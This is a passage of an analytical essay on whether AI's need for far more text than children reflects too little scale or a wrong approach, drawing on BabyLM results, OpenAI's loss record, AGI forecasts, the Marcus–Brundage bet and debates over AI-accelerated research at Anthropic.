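The best-known test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". The model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. EWoK uses a similar method to test basic knowledge of the world. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the other tests for 2026. Some require further training, for example to answer questions about a passage. Others measure how human-like a model is, by checking whether it gives lower probabilities to words that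 slow readers down and whether it learns words in roughly the order children do.

Small models are good at grammar. The organisers reported that the 2023 winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, scored about 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people agree with the BLiMP answers about 89% of the time. But on EWoK, which tests knowledge of the world, GPT-BERT scored only 55% and 58%, barely better than guessing. With about as many words as a child hears, a network can learn to tell good sentences from bad ones almost as well as a person, but that much text alone doesn't teach it nearly as much about the world as a child knows.

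Results from 2026 are harder to compare, because the contest added a track that mixes English, Dutch and Chinese. By early May, months before the deadline, the best English BLiMP score in that track was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The paper's own model, trained on 100 million words of French, scored 85.97% on a Quebec French counterpart of BLiMP.

Changes to the network's design and the training exercise helped most. GPT-BERT alternates between two exercises, predicting the next word and filling in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. The second lets a model practise on the same sentence many times with different words missing, which is probably why it suits small collections of text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track also filled in hidden words, and changed which words it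 hid as training went on.

Imitating childhood more directly has mostly failed. Many teams in 2023 ordered their training text from easy to hard, with little success, although a childlike sequence of pictures did help Lu and colleagues' image classifiers. Entrants could also train on images with captions, or use a larger teacher model to respond to the small model's output and rate it. Choshen and colleagues report that no image entry beat the organisers' baselines and no teacher entry beat the best text-only models. The organisers have closed both tracks, partly for lack of entries.

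### What else a child has to learn from

Evolution may have supplied some of the data a child seems to do without, since a child's brain already has some structure at birth. But the human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in 750 megabytes, and most of them have nothing to do with the brain. GPT-2's training text was about fifty times larger. Evolution cannot have passed on much content, and certainly no English. It could have passed on a good way of learning. If so, the comparison between children and machines is still fair, and the machines lack that way of learning.

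Researchers can try to supply such a head start. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), a BabyLM entry trains first on a mixture of what the paper calls structural data and then on language, so that the network already has some useful tendencies when language training begins. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) warns that with so little text, a model's behaviour depends mainly on its design, its starting parameters and the training procedure. A BabyLM model may therefore resemble a child because of choices its engineers made for other reasons.

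Children also see and touch things. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. But most of those bytes repeat what the eye saw a moment earlier. Children born blind also learn to talk on nearly the same schedule as sighted children, so sight can't be the main reason children need so few words. Sight could easily explain much of the EWoK result, since someone who has watched a cup fall doesn't need to read about it. The failure of the image entries is weak evidence against this, because captioned web photographs are a poor substitute for years of seeing and touching things.

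Children also ask questions, try out words and see what happens, rather than just listening. The BabyLM teacher experiments were a crude version of this, and the title of one 2025 study gives the result: *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM (But Neither Is Developmentally Inspired Reinforcement Learning)*. But a program that rates sentences is very different from a parent who hands over a biscuit when the child asks for one, so this objection remains largely untested.

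The strongest objection to the headline ratio is that Llama 3 can discuss tax law and organic chemistry and write programs, and no 12-year-old can. A fair comparison would measure how much text each needs to reach the same ability. On grammar, the ratio then falls from 110,000 to close to one. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the remaining text is needed for breadth and how much reflects inefficiency. Comparison with an adult specialist suggests that breadth doesn't explain the whole gap, because a chemist has read perhaps a few hundred million words in a lifetime, and a model trained on only those words would be poor at chemistry.

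### More computing power for the same text

A child learns from relatively few words but uses a lot of computation. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain, with a wide margin of error. Over 12 years, that is about 4 × 10^23 operations. Chinchilla's training took about 6 × 10^23, while a BabyLM entry with 100 million parameters that sees a billion words uses less than 10^18. On these figures, a child uses about as much computation as Chinchilla's training did, on a ten-thousandth of the text. Choshen and colleagues decided not to limit computing power partly because their entrants probably use less than a child has.

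Just rereading the text is a poor use of that power. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that text repeated for up to four passes was nearly as useful as new text, but that the benefit then faded. Eventually the network overfits, memorising its training text and getting worse at predicting other text.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford looked for better ways to train on limited data. They fixed the data at 200 million tokens and assumed unlimited computing power. First, they strengthened *weight decay*, which pulls every parameter towards zero and discourages memorising. With the best setting, 30 times the usual one, results on the same text kept improving as networks grew to 1.4 billion parameters. Chinchilla's ratio would suggest about 10 million for so little data. Second, they trained several networks separately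 and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training one large network.

The standard recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much data to reach the loss that the combined changes achieved. That figure is extrapolated to an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size. But a single network an eighth of the group's total size could learn from the group's predictions and keep 83% of the benefit of averaging, so the gains don't depend on running an enormous system.

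The result shows that ordinary training wastes text, and that scale can recover some of that waste when developers hold the data fixed. But a 5.17-fold improvement would only reduce a 110,000-fold gap to about 21,000-fold.

### Larger networks, or programs?

Gwern thinks the remedy could be a much more extreme version of this. Developers usually train a moderately sized network on as much text as they can find. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) suggests training extremely large networks on a small, varied, carefully filtered dataset instead. By the rough count Alexander used, a brain has 100 trillion connections, so a 12-year-old has about a million for every word heard. Llama 3's smallest version had one parameter for every 1,875 training tokens.

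Size alone would let such a network memorise everything, so the second ingredient is a very high learning rate, which makes each training step change the parameters a great deal. Gwern expects these large changes to push the network out of solutions that rely on memorised details, until it reaches one that generalises as people do. He connects this with *grokking*, in which a small network trained on arithmetic first memorises the answers and then, long afterwards, suddenly starts solving new problems. The idea would also explain why people remember so little of what they read, and Gwern predicts that such a network would be immune to adversarial attacks.

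Gwern labels the proposal "unlikely" to be right and rates its importance ten out of ten. Kim's results support it a little, because very large networks learned more from the same text once something stopped them from memorising it. But averaging several networks worked better than enlarging one, which fits the proposal less well. The proposal would be awkward to test properly because Gwern expects the network to perform poorly until near the end of training, so a cheap pilot run would look like a failure whether he is right or wrong. He suggests training networks of several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, then testing them on arithmetic and small images chosen to be hard.

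The rival proposal is to replace the network's way of learning. *No shortcuts to knowledge*, an essay that sides with Marcus against Alexander, argues that a system should learn by writing programs, and that this can generalise from little data in a way that deep learning cannot "no matter how much we scale it". A short program that reproduces three examples usually captures the rule behind them, because it is too short to include their accidental details as well. A network has millions of adjustable numbers and can fit the same three examples in countless ways, most of them shortcuts. Programs can also represent causes, so the learner can change one line and work out what would have happened.

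The best evidence that a machine can learn from as little data as a person is a 2015 experiment by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum. They showed people and machines one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to pick out another example of it among 20 characters. People made 4.5% errors, the best neural network made 8%, and a system that treated each character as a small program for moving a pen made 3.3%. That system reached human-level performance from a single example, but the researchers had built in the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes, which has no obvious equivalent in a subject like tax law.

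Learning as program writing has generally had this problem. Somebody has to provide the basic operations, and searching through their combinations quickly becomes infeasible as programs get longer. Language models have since removed much of this difficulty by writing the programs themselves, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC games. This counts against the claim that no amount of scaling would let deep learning generalise from a few examples. It doesn't settle whether AI can learn from as little data as a child, because Astra learned to program from an enormous amount of code. A program-writing system that developed a child's abilities from a child's data would strongly support the essay, but nobody has built one.

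### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's own record of pretraining loss. Until then, it was largely guesswork whether developers were getting more out of pretraining through better methods or just through size. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, thinks most of the intelligence in modern AI systems comes from training a better predictor of text. His record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on how well they predicted the same body of code from OpenAI's internal software, which the company had kept out of training.

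METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity, another name for the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gives to the right token grew by about 2% a year before the change and now grows by about 17%. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is four to ten, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

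A standard scaling law predicts the opposite. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) points out that the law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. Multiplying computing power by a given factor therefore always removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by less each year. For the loss to fall seven times faster, the yearly growth factor would have to be raised to at least the seventh power. A company that had been tripling its effective computing power every year would have to multiply it by more than 2,000 in a year. Nobody can buy hardware that fast, so either the methods improved a great deal or the earlier years were abnormal.

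The earlier years were abnormal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied the accumulated research all at once, and trained a series of larger models on computing power it already had. If so, the slow line reflects a stall at OpenAI rather than the normal pace, and the factor of seven exaggerates the change. Anthropic's record, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports this. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling before.

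The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI admits that the body of test code is small, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that, starting with GPT-4o, OpenAI's models split text into tokens differently. Adding more code to the training mixture will also improve this number without improving the method. These problems could distort the curve, but probably not enough to account for all of the recent drop.

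gw's explanation still leaves a lot of room for better methods, since it includes two years of research. Estimating how much they contributed would require knowing the computing power used to train each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against it. If the new models lie further along the old line, OpenAI has scaled up, and if they lie below it, the company has learned to get more from each operation. A third plot, against the amount of training text, would show whether the models are getting closer to children in how little text they need, but no company has published one.

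The best evidence on methods from outside the companies comes from Patel and Han, who trained small models with different combinations of the publicly known training recipe and the best public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the computing power needed for the same ability by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. So most of the gain at this scale came from choosing and cleaning the data. But their largest runs used only 10^19 operations. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods do little for small models and much more for large ones, so the experiment probably undervalues the recipes. Patel and Han think the recipes mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible, which would make the effects of method and scale hard to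 separate.

Much of what changed in these years also does not show up in the loss. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general capability index as 127 and 149. It attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The index shows no jump in early 2026 to match the one in the loss. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that improving this can raise test scores without changing the loss.

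### What a model keeps after release

A child keeps learning every day. A trained language model can also learn quickly, often from a few examples in its prompt. On tests of learning after pretraining, such as the ARC games, the best models are no longer obviously worse than people at learning from little data. But this ability seems to depend on the enormous amount of pretraining. Choshen and colleagues report that models of BabyLM size can hardly be taught to learn from examples in a prompt.

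Because the model's parameters are fixed, whatever it picks up exists only in its current text and is lost when the conversation ends. The usual remedy is a memory outside the network, where software saves notes or past conversations and puts the relevant ones back into the prompt next time. This works well for facts, such as a user's job or the layout of a program, and for rules that can be put into words. It works less well for skills. A pianist's notes on a piece do not replace having practised it, and a model with a thousand pages of notes has to find and reread the right page every time.

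Developers can also change the parameters by adding conversations or results to the training data and releasing a new version. The model then learns in batches, from many users' data mixed together. These updates can be frequent. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported that it updated its autocomplete model several times a day based on which suggestions programmers accepted. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The model did learn on the job, but this took hundreds of millions of requests a day.

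Test-time training, which helped small networks with the ARC puzzles, comes closer to what a person does, but the changes to the network's parameters usually last for only one puzzle. Keeping them risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training a network on something new overwrites some of what it learned before. Researchers have known about this problem since the 1980s. Developers can prevent it by mixing old training data with the new, but each update then takes more computation. They would also have to check every user's altered copy of the network for new faults.

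The ability to retain experience looks like a missing part, because saved notes already provide a rough version of it without changing the trained network. Sutton's partner Javed would disagree, since he expects that a system able to learn continually will need training from scratch. It is harder to tell whether the amount of text needed for pretraining reflects a missing part or a wrong approach. No added part has reduced that amount by more than a small factor, and no rival method has yet learned as much from less text.

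## Forecasts that rest on how the gap is read

How someone reads a gap also affects when they expect it to close. A forecaster who thinks systems only need to grow can estimate how long the growth will take. One who thinks the approach is wrong has to wait for somebody to find a better one, and it's hard to predict when that will happen.

### How the reading sets the date

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a gap would close if *effective compute* grew 100-fold. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better methods, so a method that needs half as many operations counts as a doubling. If it grows fourfold a year:

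years to close the gap = ln(100) / ln(4) = 3.3

Now suppose that the gap needs one discovery instead, and that researchers have a 10% chance of making it in any year. The chance that they still haven't made it after t years is 0.9^t, which falls to one half at:

median wait = ln(0.5) / ln(0.9) = 6.6 years

The wait could be far longer, since there is a 12% chance that the discovery is still missing after 20 years.

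Most people give both readings some weight. Let p be someone's belief that scale is enough. After 3.3 years the discovery has a 29.5% chance of having arrived, so:

chance that the gap has closed after 3.3 years = p + (1 − p) × 0.295

This reaches 50% when p is about 29%. Anyone with a higher p has the same median as someone who is certain that scale is enough.

| Belief that scale is enough | Years until a 50% chance of closing | Years until a 90% chance |
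|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 15.3 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 18.5 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 20.9 |
| 0% | 6.6 | 21.9 |

Two forecasters who put the probability that scaling is enough at 80% and 30% would therefore name the same median date. Their disagreement would appear only if someone asked each of them for the date by which they would be almost sure.

We can forecast the wait for a missing part in the same way as the wait for the discovery, but the chance of success each year is higher. If engineers have a 50% chance of adding the part each year, the median wait is one year.

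*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), mentions a "moving horizon" bias. Forecasters tend to put general intelligence 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, though the evidence comes from a small dataset. Under the model, someone waiting for a discovery that has the same chance of happening each year should forecast this way, because each year without it leaves the median as far away as before. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who expects scaling to be enough, because their forecast date should get closer each year.

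### What researchers expect

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report by a panel of 24 researchers, together with a survey of 475 people. About 67% of the respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

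News reports narrowed the survey's question. The survey asked about current approaches in general, but Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented it as a question about large language models. The narrower claim follows, since language models are among those approaches, but the headline obscures that most respondents also doubted the existing alternatives.

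According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel listed long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events as missing. Respondents could answer "unlikely" whether they thought engineers could add these to a trained network or would have to start again to get them. The answer also doesn't indicate dates. With the invented numbers above, a respondent who gave scale a 30% chance could answer "unlikely" and still have a median of 3.3 years. The survey is also old for this field. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when developers had only just begun to scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, so some respondents may have counted reasoning models as a current approach and others as a new one.

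Sarma and colleagues call the question of whether scaling will suffice "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". Their preferred test is whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more do better on unfamiliar tasks, not just on benchmarks. This test would be less informative than it sounds if developers also changed the training method, as they have in most cases so far.

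Forecast dates also depend on how the milestone is defined. In a large 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the equivalent date in a survey from the year before.

### Forecasts that can be scored

Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has few resolved forecasts, but some have been resolved since. In a 2025 survey they describe, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these seven mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, was proved in November 2026, 14 years before the deadline. If that counts as AI solving the problem, despite Alpöge's part in the proof, the first group's forecast was much better, though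 one outcome can't show who forecasts well in general.

Marcus's 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall is harder to judge, because he didn't say which measure would stop improving or when. The claim was wrong if it meant that progress would stop, since Sarma and colleagues report that scores on the MMLU exam rose from about 44% for GPT-3 to over 86% for several models by 2024. It holds up better as a claim that larger pretraining runs would leave important abilities missing, because pretraining alone barely raised scores on ARC's first set of puzzles. His claim that AI will need explicit symbols is still unsettled, partly because people disagree about whether a network that writes its own programs confirms it.

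*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, was much more specific. In it, AI automates all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, later data had raised this to about 75%. The result depends on the averaging method. In February, counting each prediction separately instead of grouping similar ones had given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. So the scenario was too fast for 2025, but much closer than a forecast of no progress would have been.

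### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus has since made a forecast that others can judge. In December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident for the bet to be worth taking for the money alone. Both warn that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not doubt on Marcus's part.

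A panel of judges will decide the bet. They can count a task as done even if nobody has built a system for it, provided the task looks feasible with about $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work. Most of the tasks seem to have no published test on the bet's terms, so the table gives the nearest evidence.

| Task | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including the jokes, motives and plot twist | Open; no direct test |
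| 2. Do the same for a new novel | Open; no direct test |
| 3. Write engaging obituaries of New York Times quality without invented facts | Open; one obvious invention is enough to fail |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Done for small grid games, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's settings; other games are a wider test |
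| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Open; software can check that a case exists, but not that the argument persuades |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Open; length is no longer the obstacle, but "bug-free" is a strict standard |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Open; depends on the judges' taste |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Open; depends on the judges' taste |
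| 9. Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Closest in mathematics, for which there is no Nobel Prize |
| 10. Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably close; nobody seems to have run the agreed test |

The tenth task has changed most. Marcus and Brundage softened it after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The system must now convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and these papers may rely only on results that are already in the formal libraries or within easy reach of them. OpenAI's models have since produced a checkable version of a major new proof in a day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But these are a few chosen successes, and the bet requires the system to convert all 20 papers.

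Brundage needs eight of the ten tasks, so if the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, he needs all the others, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. Even if each of those eight had an independent 90% chance, he would have only a 43% chance of getting them all. An early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance of winning at 83%, based on only 54 forecasters.

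Most of the tasks require judgement about quality and can't be checked automatically, so the bet is a good test of whether the recent gains extend beyond mathematics and programming. It is a worse test of Marcus's diagnosis, because AI could fail at screenplays for reasons other than a lack of symbols, and a hybrid system could win the bet for Brundage while confirming much of what Marcus has argued.

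### Work that clients have paid for

Paid work has a better-defined standard than an Oscar. The *Remote Labor Index*, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 verified freelancers, and human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

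| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first three scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, although The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Anthropic published the last score in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The same announcement gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so only one model made the latest jump.

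These scores don't isolate the effect of scale, because the Center for AI Safety paired the July models with better software for acting over many steps, and developers had also changed the models' training. But completing an entire project from a client's brief is very different from taking a multiple-choice exam, so better guessing is an unlikely explanation for a rise from 2.5% to 41.3%.

The scores from October 2025 and November 2026 are consistent with several forecasts, depending on how the gap is read. A straight line through the two scores reaches 80% after another 13 months. If the odds of success instead grow by the same factor again, the score reaches 95%. If the remaining projects all need something that the models lack, such as the ability to judge reliably whether a drawing looks right, the score could level off well below 80%.

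OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' work show how uneven the ability still is. OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, subtitled "The jagged frontier", in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Research tasks done without human help | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work, March | 23% |
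| Two to four hours, October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours, March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours, October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems, August to October | 79% |
| Writing code for running and serving models, August to October | 25% |

If agents failed at a constant rate per hour, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would imply about 21% on six-hour ones. The agents succeeded on 35% of the six-hour tasks, so length explains only part of the failures. The kind of task seems to matter a lot, as the gap between 79% and 25% also suggests. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise since March can't be attributed to ability alone.

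None of this shows whether AI companies will make money. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, but that figure doesn't measure what the AI was worth to them. A client who hires an AI with a 41.3% success rate also has to check which results are good. Competition may pass most of the benefit on to customers. Sarma and colleagues treat economic scepticism as a separate position, because someone can expect very capable AI soon and still expect it to change the economy slowly. They are also wary of treating investment as evidence of ability, since the companies that spend the most often make the boldest forecasts. Neither a collapse nor a boom in AI shares would show whether deep learning is the right approach.

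### A forecast that moved back to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has revised its dates several times.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* depicts the automation of coding and the step to superintelligence in 2027 |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
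| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 |

The December delay, described in *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), came largely from expecting AI to help less with AI research before coding was fully automated. By the time of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the group had new data on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long people need, that a model completes with a given success rate. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also decided, based on his impression of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, that a model would need a horizon of one year, not three, to automate coding. With steady doubling every four months, this second change alone brings the forecast date for automated coding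 forward by about six months.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. They switched to estimating how much AI speeds up programmers and extending that trend.

The November revision had a different cause, an 11-week study of Anthropic that METR conducted from the inside. As 杨 reports, METR estimated that the combined benchmark score of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

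Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had not expected this. The chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. They now all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

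Different methods give different dates. Extending the recent trend in *research taste*, roughly the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research work that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending the trend in employees' own reports of how much faster they work gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The median is later if the runs must also show a smaller speed-up in May.

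Like the first calculation in this section's example of a 100-fold gap, the simple methods estimate how long present growth will take to reach a threshold. They have no term for a discovery that might not happen. Leaving it out is reasonable if AI research mostly requires more of the abilities that models already have, but much less reasonable if it requires a new one.

### What the sceptics answer

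Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's conclusions in a detailed explainer. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains what changed his mind. His is the most damaging sceptical reply because he accepts that Anthropic's progress has accelerated and disputes only the cause and the consequences.

One alternative cause is faster growth in *experimental compute*, the computing power researchers use to try out ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute. Experimental compute probably did grow faster than usual, because a company whose researchers get more done should want to give them more of it. In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling its usual growth rate would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no change in how much AI helps.

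Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds up research as much as some estimates suggest. Anthropic's staff had used emoji in informal polls to report how much AI sped up their work, with answers as high as 12 times in October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli had used a factor of 7 in his explainer. He now calculates that, if 7 were right, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. By the same method, that answer implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

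People do misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is a good reason to distrust a poll. The answers to OpenAI's survey are also guesses, and they concern a different company.

Tadepalli's explanation also accounts for only part of METR's central estimate of 1.9. A speed-up of 1.3 for each researcher gives only 1.10 to 1.12 for overall progress, and multiplying the higher figure by 1.24 gives about 1.4. He expects AI's true contribution to be somewhat higher than the survey implies, which would narrow the difference.

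His other objection holds even if METR is right about everything. METR's report concerns AI research, where experiments can be scored. Extending that progress to all expert work may require data and practice that a company can't generate on its own computers, and Anthropic's acceleration isn't evidence of whether that will happen. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence on this point. Its latest score favours the optimists more than Tadepalli's argument would suggest, although more than half of the projects still fail.

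*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with what AI does inside companies. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives September's best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times Naam's estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal tasks. The 12-minute estimate can be consistent with agents finishing 46% of tasks that last two to four hours. If agents are good at some kinds of work and bad at others, their average success rate drops below 80% even on short tasks and then declines slowly as tasks get longer. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. The 12-minute estimate therefore reflects how reliable agents are across all the tasks researchers give them, and is a poor guide to the longest job they can do.

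That still matters for a forecast of full automation, which requires AI to handle the bad cases too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that small changes in an exponential growth rate move the date a lot. Anthropic could narrow the range of dates by publishing how fast its experimental compute has grown. The public version of METR's report omits the evidence behind its conclusion about training compute, and Naam blames Anthropic for having the most compelling evidence removed.
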